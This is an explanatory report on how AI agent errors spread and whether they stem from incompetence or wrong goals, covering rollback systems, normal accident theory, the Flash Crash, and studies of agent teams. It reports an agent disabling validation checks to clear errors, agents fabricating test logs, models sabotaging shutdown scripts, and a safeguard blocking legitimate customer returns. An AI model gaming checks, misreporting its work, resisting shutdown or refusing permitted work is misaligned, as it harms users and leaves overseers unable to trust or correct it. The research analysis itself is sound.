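In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to guess which of two observations came first. If the order is nearly always obvious, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. If the order could go either way, an agent can probably move back and forth. The model needs no human labels, but it learns what usually happens, which may differ from what is possible. If nobody in the training data closes a door after opening it, opening a door will look irreversible.

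### Holding actions back until someone has checked them

A database transaction either makes all of its changes or leaves the database as it was. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea to the whole task of an agent working on a computer. The system accepts the result if it meets the required conditions, and otherwise rolls back the intermediate changes or compensates for them.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system of this kind that divides a task into three phases:

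1. While the agent works, Cordon applies changes to files in a separate copy. It places messages and other outside actions in an outbox without sending them.
2. Cordon checks the whole sequence against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.
3. If the sequence passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and sends what is in the outbox. If not, it discards both.

Checking an agent's steps together can catch errors that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message could include information derived from the key through the summary. Cordon records the sources of each result, so it can stop the message before anyone receives it.

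The researchers tested 45 multi-step workflows that each led to a breach of the rules. Without protection, the harmful effect went through every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45, and Cordon stopped all of them. In separate tests, rolling back a task typically took about four milliseconds. Ordinary tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, not counting the time people needed to approve actions.

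A perfect score on 45 workflows does not show how Cordon would handle errors nobody anticipated. It checks for violations of rules and permissions, so a permitted email with the wrong price could well pass. Cordon also cannot roll back a message once it has left the outbox. It can then only record what happened, to help people repair the damage. The "undo send" button in some email programs has the same limit. It works only because the program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it.

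An agent cannot always hold back its external actions until the end of a task. An agent that books a flight may need the airline's confirmation before it can arrange a hotel, so it has to make the booking partway through. Systems can handle such cases with a saga, a method from 1987 in which each step has a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, for example by cancelling the hotel and then the flight. This cannot recover a cancellation fee, and it works only if the airline and the hotel accept the cancellations.

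*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, compares several such methods and concludes that local rollback alone is not enough to deal with effects outside the system. Each method needs a specific arrangement with the outside service, such as a way to cancel an order or recognise a repeated request. The system records whether an action can be rolled back but does not automatically compensate for the action.

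### Searching for a way back before acting

POLAR takes the opposite approach and looks for an undo before the agent acts. People first write down, for each tool that changes something, which other tool could reverse it and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence that would lead back to the current state. An exact inverse scores close to 1, compensation with a loss scores somewhat less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

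φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

If four steps are fully reversible and the fifth is not, φ is 0. In the main experiment, POLAR blocked any action that scored below 0.80 or could not be completely undone.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, four of the six models improved, by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR got worse. For the shop, five of the six got worse, one of them by 0.24.

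The shop results probably reflect a conflict between reversibility and usefulness. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, but customers may legitimately ask for either. An agent that refuses every irreversible action cannot do a job that requires some of them.

It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In a test with one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed almost all the entries about possible inverses, so that POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better simply because it makes fewer changes. The researchers did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented. They also never ran the inverse sequences, so they don't know how many would have worked. Even a valid sequence could fail later if someone else had changed the booking.

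### Harm before the reversal

A reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent switches off an online shop that sells $5,000 worth of goods an hour, and a technician switches it back on three hours later, every setting may be exactly as it was. The shop has still missed up to $15,000 in sales. By contrast, permanently deleting a duplicate of an old report is irreversible and costs nothing. The total harm is roughly

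H = h × t + L

where h is the harm per hour while the wrong state lasts, t is the number of hours until someone restores it, and L is what remains afterwards. Reversibility reduces L, but it has no effect on h × t unless it also makes the repair faster.

Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that reversibility should not replace a separate judgement of severity. Their classes partly account for severity, because changes to access or availability fall in R3 even when the technical repair is simple. Under their suggested rules, an agent would have to ask before switching off the shop.

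The condition about outsiders covers cases where someone acts on an error before it is corrected. Suppose an agent deletes a patient's allergy from a hospital record, and a nurse gives the patient a dangerous drug before anyone notices. Restoring the record does not reverse the error, because the nurse has already acted on it. But a system has to classify the deletion as reversible or irreversible before it happens, when no one can know whether a nurse will open the record before it is corrected. A mistake may be reversible for only a few minutes in a record that staff consult constantly, but might remain reversible for years in an archive that nobody opens.

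## How a local error spreads in a tightly coupled system

A nurse who acts on a wrong record carries an error beyond the system where it began. Other machines can do the same, and much faster. Suppose that each component that fails brings down m others on average. If m is below 1, a single fault leads to an average of

N = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

failures in all, counting the first. That is 2 failures when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. Once m reaches 1, the formula gives no limit, and the failure may continue until it runs out of components or someone disconnects them. The first fault can be equally small in every case. Tight coupling raises m, because the parts of the system affect one another quickly and with little slack, so a fault reaches the next part before anyone can contain it.

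### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the emergency pumps could not replace them because workers had left two valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but nobody in the control room understood the situation they produced together.

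Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a linear system, by contrast, steps follow one another in a familiar order. Tight coupling means processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is little spare time, material or equipment. He charted industries by both properties.

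| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A nuclear plant can fail quickly and in ways its operators don't expect, so they have to work out what is happening while it gets worse. A dam can also fail quickly, but engineers understand how. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a department can usually wait a week while someone sorts them out.

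Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. He thought designers could not remove them entirely, partly because every added safety device brings new interactions. Managers also face conflicting requirements, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling calls for immediate obedience to a central plan. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, arguing that better testing can make accidents rarer but cannot cover every interaction between a complex weapon and its surroundings.

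Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. On US aircraft carriers, jets landed within a minute or so of one another on a crowded deck. The crews trained constantly, several people watched for the same problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. Air traffic controllers helped one another when traffic was heavy. The researchers concluded that good organisation can make complex, tightly coupled systems highly reliable.

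Air traffic control is a debatable counterexample, because controllers can keep aircraft in holding patterns or on the ground. Perrow thought the industry had become safer partly by loosening its coupling.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of US nuclear weapons. He expected this case to favour the Berkeley group, since no accidental nuclear war had occurred, but he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

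Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. The alarm network was a safety measure, and it carried a false alarm from one state to another. But a defender of the Berkeley view could reply that the officer on the runway was exactly the kind of human backup it recommends. Neither theory predicts a particular accident rate, so a near miss can support both. The theories differ mainly on how much confidence a good safety record deserves. The Berkeley view is weaker for fast automated systems because it depends on people having time to intervene, as the officer did by driving onto the runway.

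### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the event in a joint report that September. The programs involved followed trading rules and were not AI agents in the current sense.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

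High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too. With few other buyers left, their programs passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The selling program could not distinguish this activity from real demand. If trading doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a rule to sell 9% of volume doubles the sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even if nobody new wants to buy. The extra contracts are then quickly resold, which raises the volume again.

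The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. It lost the last 12.75 points, over 1%, in roughly half a second. Almost half of that final drop took five milliseconds, as the price reached traders' stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds because further stop orders were about to push the price outside a set range. That was too short for anyone to analyse the market, but it interrupted the cycle of falling prices and automatic sales and gave buyers time to place orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

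CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that its market stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such pause, kept dropping. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single event cannot show that prices would have fallen further without it. Still, the timing and the known mechanism make the company's explanation credible.

In the stock market, individual firms had their own pauses. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, which protected the firms but removed buyers from the market. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a cent each. The regulators and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier values.

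Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the days before. This fits Perrow's theory, since programs that each worked as intended could together produce a collapse. The official explanation of the trigger may be incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Whichever order mattered most, its effect depended on how the other programs responded.

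### What slack and circuit breakers do

Slack lets a system absorb a fault without passing it on. Suppose a group of identical servers shares its work equally, with each running at a fraction u of its capacity. If a fraction f of them stop and the others take over their work, the load on each remaining server becomes

u ÷ (1 − f)

If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity and two fail, the other eight can take over the work by running at 87.5%. If four fail, the other six would each have to run at about 117%, so they are likely to fail as well. The group can survive only if the share of servers that fail is no more than the share of capacity that is normally idle. A company that removes idle servers to save money loses this protection.

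Microsoft's email and office services failed in a similar way on 12 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made certain network servers unresponsive under increased load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal and would have expected no disruption without the defect. As capacity became unavailable, the service automatically redistributed traffic.

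*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that people in 74 countries and territories noticed problems within about an hour. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding. The software change behind the defect had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. An operator might therefore have had good evidence that each part worked without knowing how the whole system would behave.

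A circuit breaker cuts a connection to stop a fault from spreading. It can act before anyone knows the cause, which avoids the kind of delay that occurred at Knight Capital while staff diagnosed the problem. But it works well only if the rest of the system can manage without the disconnected part. Pausing the whole E-mini market gave every trader the same few seconds, while the separate pauses in the stock market left fewer buyers to absorb the sales.

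A circuit breaker can also make people act sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the rule stopped trading. A halt is more useful when participants cannot gain by acting before it, as with servers or cars.

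### When every copy makes the same mistake

A fault can appear in many places without passing from one to another, because thousands of systems may run the same program or AI model. If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail on average. How much the number varies from day to day depends on the correlation ρ between any two copies, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is

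√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

where N is the number of copies and p is the chance that each one fails.

| Correlation ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

If 1,000 copies each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, a team that can handle 30 failures a day will almost never fall behind. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 copies fail on the same 1% of days and none fail on the rest. Both cases average 10 failures a day, so a test that measures only the failure rate cannot distinguish them. Independent errors average out as the fleet grows, but at a correlation of 0.1 the standard deviation of daily failures remains about 3% of the fleet even with a million copies.

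Scharre calls the military version of this danger "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side. A software error, an unexpected feature of the surroundings, hacking, or an enemy who has learned how to manipulate the weapons could cause it. The total damage could then far exceed what any one weapon could do. Soldiers also make the same mistakes as each other, especially if they share training or receive the same false report, but a newly discovered software flaw can affect every identical weapon at once. Mass fratricide remains hypothetical, and Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist.

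Driverless cars provide a documented and much milder case. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the five of its 13 operating areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

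Three cars in one place are weak evidence of a common fault, because human drivers also sometimes follow one another into a closed road. The longer record is stronger evidence of one. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier nationwide pause. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but California's regulators found that its cars continued to enter construction zones.

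Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the recent incidents. A central halt could take its whole fleet off the roads where it was making the mistake, which nobody can do with all the human drivers who misjudge roadworks. The halt was narrow enough that Waymo could still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Nobody knows how many crashes it prevented. It came six days after the Burlingame incident, and if the fault had been causing crashes every hour, that would have been too late to prevent many of them.

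Waymo's safety record is good on average, but it does not show how dangerous a fault shared across its cars could be. The company calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. An update can introduce an error in every car as well as correct one.

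### Errors in teams of agents

Developers also combine AI agents into teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. In principle, the members could catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by comparing a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. A project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents had no direct contact with one another.

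In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

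Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one and five points for the two weaker models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A small gap on one task therefore does not mean that a model will have a small gap on another.

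The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did find that the program failed to detect sick patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to others, explain it away or ignore it. The original error could be a small choice in one module, and it reached the final program because no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

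Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Having the manager appoint a coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better. So did having the manager write a safety document for the whole team before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, across all five models.

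| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The document seems to have worked differently from the safety lead, which could explain why combining the two worked best. It did not make agents test more or find more problems, so the researchers infer that it made them more cautious when building their own parts.

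The safety lead's success complicates the case for narrow permissions. An agent that stays within its assigned files cannot damage the rest of the project or repair faults there. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assignment is often sensible, since agents that exceed their role can also cause harm. Giving one agent wide authority restores responsibility for the whole project, but that agent's mistakes could then affect every part of it. A lead that can inspect and test every part but needs approval to make changes might avoid some of that danger, though the researchers did not test this.

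The study has other limits. It forced a conflict between safety and cost, so it does not show how often ordinary teams go wrong. A Claude model identified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The statistical link between that behaviour and the results does not prove causation, and it was much weaker in the news task. The researchers tested only Claude models, and every team consisted of copies of one model, so a mixed team might notice more.

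Srinivasan and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the problem is broader than one experiment. Cemri and colleagues (2025) grouped failures in teams of language-model agents into faults in the system's design, conflicts between agents and gaps in checking the work. Shapira and colleagues (2026) observed agents taking destructive actions during several weeks in a live laboratory.

### Where coupling is tight today

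Several important systems are already tightly coupled, but the authority AI holds in them varies widely. Much of their automation follows fixed rules, so not all of it counts as AI.

| Setting | How a fault can spread | Documented automation | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Falling prices set off more sales | Programs place orders without a person approving each one | AI traders built on similar models all sell together |
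| Power grids | A failed line shifts its load to others | Relays disconnect lines automatically, and machine learning helps forecast supply and demand | An AI controller makes a regional imbalance worse |
| Cloud infrastructure | Traffic moves from failed servers to working ones | Some AI agents can change or delete live systems | Copies of an agent damage many companies' systems at once |
| Military warning and defence | One side's response becomes the other's warning | Some air defences can fire automatically after people activate that mode | Opposing systems escalate a conflict before people can stop them |

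In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a trading model could learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely, though that would be closer to a wrong goal than to incompetence. AI appeared to have limited authority in a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. About 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered all kinds of financial work and is now two years old, so it cannot show how much trading AI agents control today.

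Failures can cascade through a power grid without any AI involved. In August 2003, overloaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected, which shifted electricity to other lines and overloaded them too. A software fault had silenced the local control room's alarms. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Better AI forecasts can give operators more slack, but a wrong forecast can leave them with too little, even if the AI controls no switches.

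AI's direct authority is clearest in cloud infrastructure, where agents such as the one at PocketOS have worked with credentials for live systems. AI can also strain these systems indirectly. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, US banks, airlines and the National Security Agency. Officials found no sign of an attack and blamed emerging AI capabilities, old infrastructure and a rush of updates (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). AI tools had been finding security flaws faster, so companies had more to repair. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

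*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were installing more updates at once than their systems could handle. If so, AI used up the systems' spare capacity by doing its job well, and neither an incompetent agent nor a wrong goal was necessary. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, had earlier told Fox News that he believed superintelligence was responsible (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the*). Microsoft's account of its own outage, which describes a hidden defect in a change from July, does not support his claim. Hurried updates are a more plausible explanation, but they may not account for every outage.

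Militaries already give automated systems lethal authority within a narrow area. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, because some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond to each missile. People switch on the automatic mode, and militaries have rarely used it in combat. He also described a possible "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other so quickly that people lose control of the escalation. He expects a large-scale shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades, if it happens.

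Competition could push militaries to let weapons act without human approval even if they distrust the technology, since a side that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. Commanders could limit their own systems in advance, for example by restricting where a weapon may fire and for how long. A financial exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, but no one has comparable authority over both sides of a war.

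## Whether real failures can be sorted into incompetence and wrong goals

Officials disagreed about what part AI played in the November outages. Even when an AI system clearly caused the damage, people may be unable to tell whether it lacked skill or had a wrong goal. The CoinRun researchers knew what they had rewarded and could move the coin and watch the agent play as many new levels as they liked, but someone investigating a deleted database often has only a log of one incident.

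### Wrong goals that look like incompetence

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. Every example came from a demonstration, some of which used crude differences between training and testing, and Hadshar found no case of real-world harm. Researchers could observe only the systems' behavior, so they could not confirm which goal a system had learned, or whether it had learned one.

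Hadshar also argued that a wrong goal often comes with a capability failure. One example is an image classifier that learns to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of malignancy, because doctors tend to measure the tumours that worry them. It will misjudge many tumours in more varied photographs. We could explain these mistakes by calling it either a skilled ruler detector with the wrong goal or a poor cancer detector.

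A hospital that tested this classifier on varied photographs would probably notice the mistakes and reject it. Hadshar therefore thought developers were unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals, which might explain why deployed examples were scarce. This is less reassuring if the learned goal differs from the intended one only in rare situations, because tests would reveal the difference only if they included one of those situations.

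Later experiments support the idea that incompetence and wrong goals can occur together. Researchers sometimes give a language model a little extra training, called fine-tuning, to make it misbehave so that they can study it. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) examined several such models. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94% to 78%, and fine-tuning it to exploit scoring rules reduced its accuracy to 74%. When the researchers asked the insecure-code model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Other fine-tuned models kept their mathematical ability but still contradicted themselves, so lost skill cannot fully explain the incoherence.

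### The search for deployed cases

The clearest deployed case in Hadshar's review is a healthcare screening system trained to predict the cost of patients' care. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Researchers could identify the fault because they knew what the system was predicting and could compare it with patients' actual health. Strictly, this is specification gaming, in which a system does well on an objective that its developers chose badly, rather than goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the objective is correct.

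Clear examples of goal misgeneralization in deployed systems remain hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses experiments to illustrate both routes to a wrong goal. Besides the coin experiment, it describes a study in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers more accurate.

People also disagree about how to classify many language model failures. One researcher told Hadshar that it takes judgement to decide whether a model's false statements are specification gaming or lack of capability. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that they come from a wrong goal, because training rewards a model for guessing, which is sometimes right, but not for admitting that it doesn't know. It explains flattery and rewritten software tests in much the same way.

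A reader of the essay objected that, on this view, any departure from ideal behaviour might count as misalignment, even an ordinary software bug. The objection has some force, because training always rewards something, and with enough ingenuity we could describe almost any learned mistake as the pursuit of a goal. The distinction between incompetence and wrong goals is useful only if some failures can't be put down to wrong goals.

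### Causes in the 547 coding incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas provide the largest set of failures in deployed systems with coded causes. They assigned each of the 547 incidents one or more of seven contributing causes.

| Contributing cause | What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritization failure | Dropped a user's constraint while working on the main task | 244 | 44.6% |
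| Security criticality blindness | Treated a sensitive file like any other | 141 | 25.8% |
| Hallucination | Acted on a false picture of the system | 136 | 24.9% |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | Set up software without checking that it suited the environment | 134 | 24.5% |
| Reward exploitation | Achieved a sign of success, such as code that compiles, without solving the problem | 122 | 22.3% |
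| Contextual retrieval failure | Failed to retrieve the current state of the project | 105 | 19.2% |
| Safety guardrail over-triggering | Mistook legitimate work for a forbidden request | 15 | 2.7% |

The counts add up to 897, or about 1.6 causes per incident. Hallucination sounds like incompetence and reward exploitation like a wrong goal, but the most common cause could be either. Al Hasan and Biswas explain it partly as a breakdown of attention, in which the agent loses track of the constraint, and partly as an implicit objective that gives the constraint too little weight. The first is a lack of skill, and the second is a goal the user did not intend.

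The share of incidents that wrong goals contributed to depends heavily on whether instruction prioritization failure counts as a wrong goal. If only reward exploitation counts, the share is 22%. If both count, it is at least 45%, and could be as high as 67% if no incident involved both.

Some faults may lie outside the model, because a coding agent also includes software that supplies the model with information and runs its tools. In a sample of 15 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software, though the sample is too small to give a reliable proportion. If the software supplied an outdated file or left out the user's rule, neither incompetence nor a wrong goal in the model would explain the failure well.

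The study also labels 86 incidents "deception", because the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In 53 incidents of "fabrication", the agent produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. Al Hasan and Biswas specify that these words describe patterns in the output, not intent. An agent that falsely reports restoring a file may be covering up a failure, or it may have misread the result of its own command. The researchers depart from this definition when they write that agents change their environment to "feign task completion", which implies a purpose that incident reports cannot establish.

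### An agent that disabled the checks

In one of the incidents, a developer asked an agent to fix type mismatches, where one part of a program supplies a different kind of data than another part expects, such as text instead of a number. The agent commented out the code that validated the data, so that the computer would skip it, and left "TODO" notes in its place. The errors went away, but the program no longer validated the data.

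Al Hasan and Biswas classify this as reward exploitation, and there is a good case that the agent had a wrong goal. Developers often train coding models by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, and disabling a check can be the quickest way to get rid of an error. The agent did this repeatedly, so it was probably more than a slip. The agent later wrote that it had been taking shortcuts and needed to fix everything properly, which suggests it could tell a real repair from a fake one.

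However, recognising a proper repair is easier than making one, and the agent may have lacked the skill to make one. Programmers also disable code temporarily and leave a TODO note to return to it later. The agent may have imitated this habit without recognising that the validation was essential. A system trying to pass off unfinished work as complete would be unlikely to leave visible notes. Its later admission is weak evidence too, since language models tend to agree with users who criticise them.

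Shah and colleagues' test could help decide between these explanations. The developer could restore the original project and rerun the same model with an added instruction to keep every check active. If the model then repaired the code, it already had the skill. If it still failed after several attempts and some guidance, it probably lacked the skill. But few developers would do this, and those who did would get the answer only after the harm had happened.

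Both explanations may be partly right. Suppose the agent can repair 70% of such errors and disables the check whenever it can't repair one. Training that raised its success rate to 90% would cut the number of disabled checks by two-thirds, which would suggest incompetence. Training it to report its failures honestly would eliminate the disabled checks without making it a better programmer, which would suggest a wrong goal.

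### What controlled tests can separate

Researchers can separate skill from goals more reliably when they design the task themselves. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave language models a choice between a harmful option that served an operational goal and a safer alternative, and many chose the harmful option. When asked separately to rate the options' harmfulness on a seven-point scale, the models gave ratings close to those of people. The researchers concluded that the models recognised the harm but prioritised the goal.

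That is good evidence that the models had the necessary knowledge, but not that they used it when choosing. Asking a model about harm directs its attention to the harm, which a business decision may not do. In Shang and colleagues' tests, models that acted unsafely usually did not treat the risk as a concern in their written reasoning. Failing to notice a risk unless asked about it could reasonably count as a lack of skill.

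*No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that worked through a computer's command line. The researchers planted some instructions that helped with the task and others that the user had not asked for. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent but scored comparatively low on keeping to the user's request, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores on these two measures were much closer together. Many agents followed the irrelevant instructions and still completed the original task, so a low score for keeping to the request does not imply a lack of general skill.

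Even a controlled test can leave the cause of a failure in dispute. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who asked models to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that the resistance largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

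They attributed the original behaviour to ambiguous instructions. But a small change in the wording made the models comply, so by Shah and colleagues' test the models already had the skill and were pursuing the wrong goal. On that reading, the wrong goal was to finish the problems, which is much less alarming than self-preservation. The experiment rules out self-preservation as the explanation for most of the behaviour, but it does not settle whether the failure was incompetence or a wrong goal.

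Jones and colleagues tried to separate deliberate harm from general mistakes by reading the agents' written reasoning. In one case, an agent turned on password login for an entire computer. They classify this as a failure of goal alignment because the agent planned the change and carried it out. But the agent planned it because it misunderstood the request, so better comprehension might have prevented it. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reached its decision.

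### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by measuring how consistent the errors were instead of trying to identify a goal. Their measure, which they now call error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose an agent should enter a payment of $100, and we run it four times. Bias is the difference between the average amount it enters and $100, and variance is the average squared distance of the four amounts from their average.

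| Agent | Amounts entered | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $110, $110, $110, $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | $90, $110, $90, $110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | $100, $120, $100, $120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| D | $0, $0, $0, $0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| E | $99, $101, $99, $101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents A and B have the same total error, but A always makes the same mistake, while B's mistakes cancel out on average.

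The researchers applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and real software problems from SWE-bench, where they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. They also used questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would want to avoid being shut down.

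The researchers linked longer reasoning and more actions to less consistent errors across tasks. They also compared attempts at the same task, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning or number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their average accuracy was similar.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest MMLU questions, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models' ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

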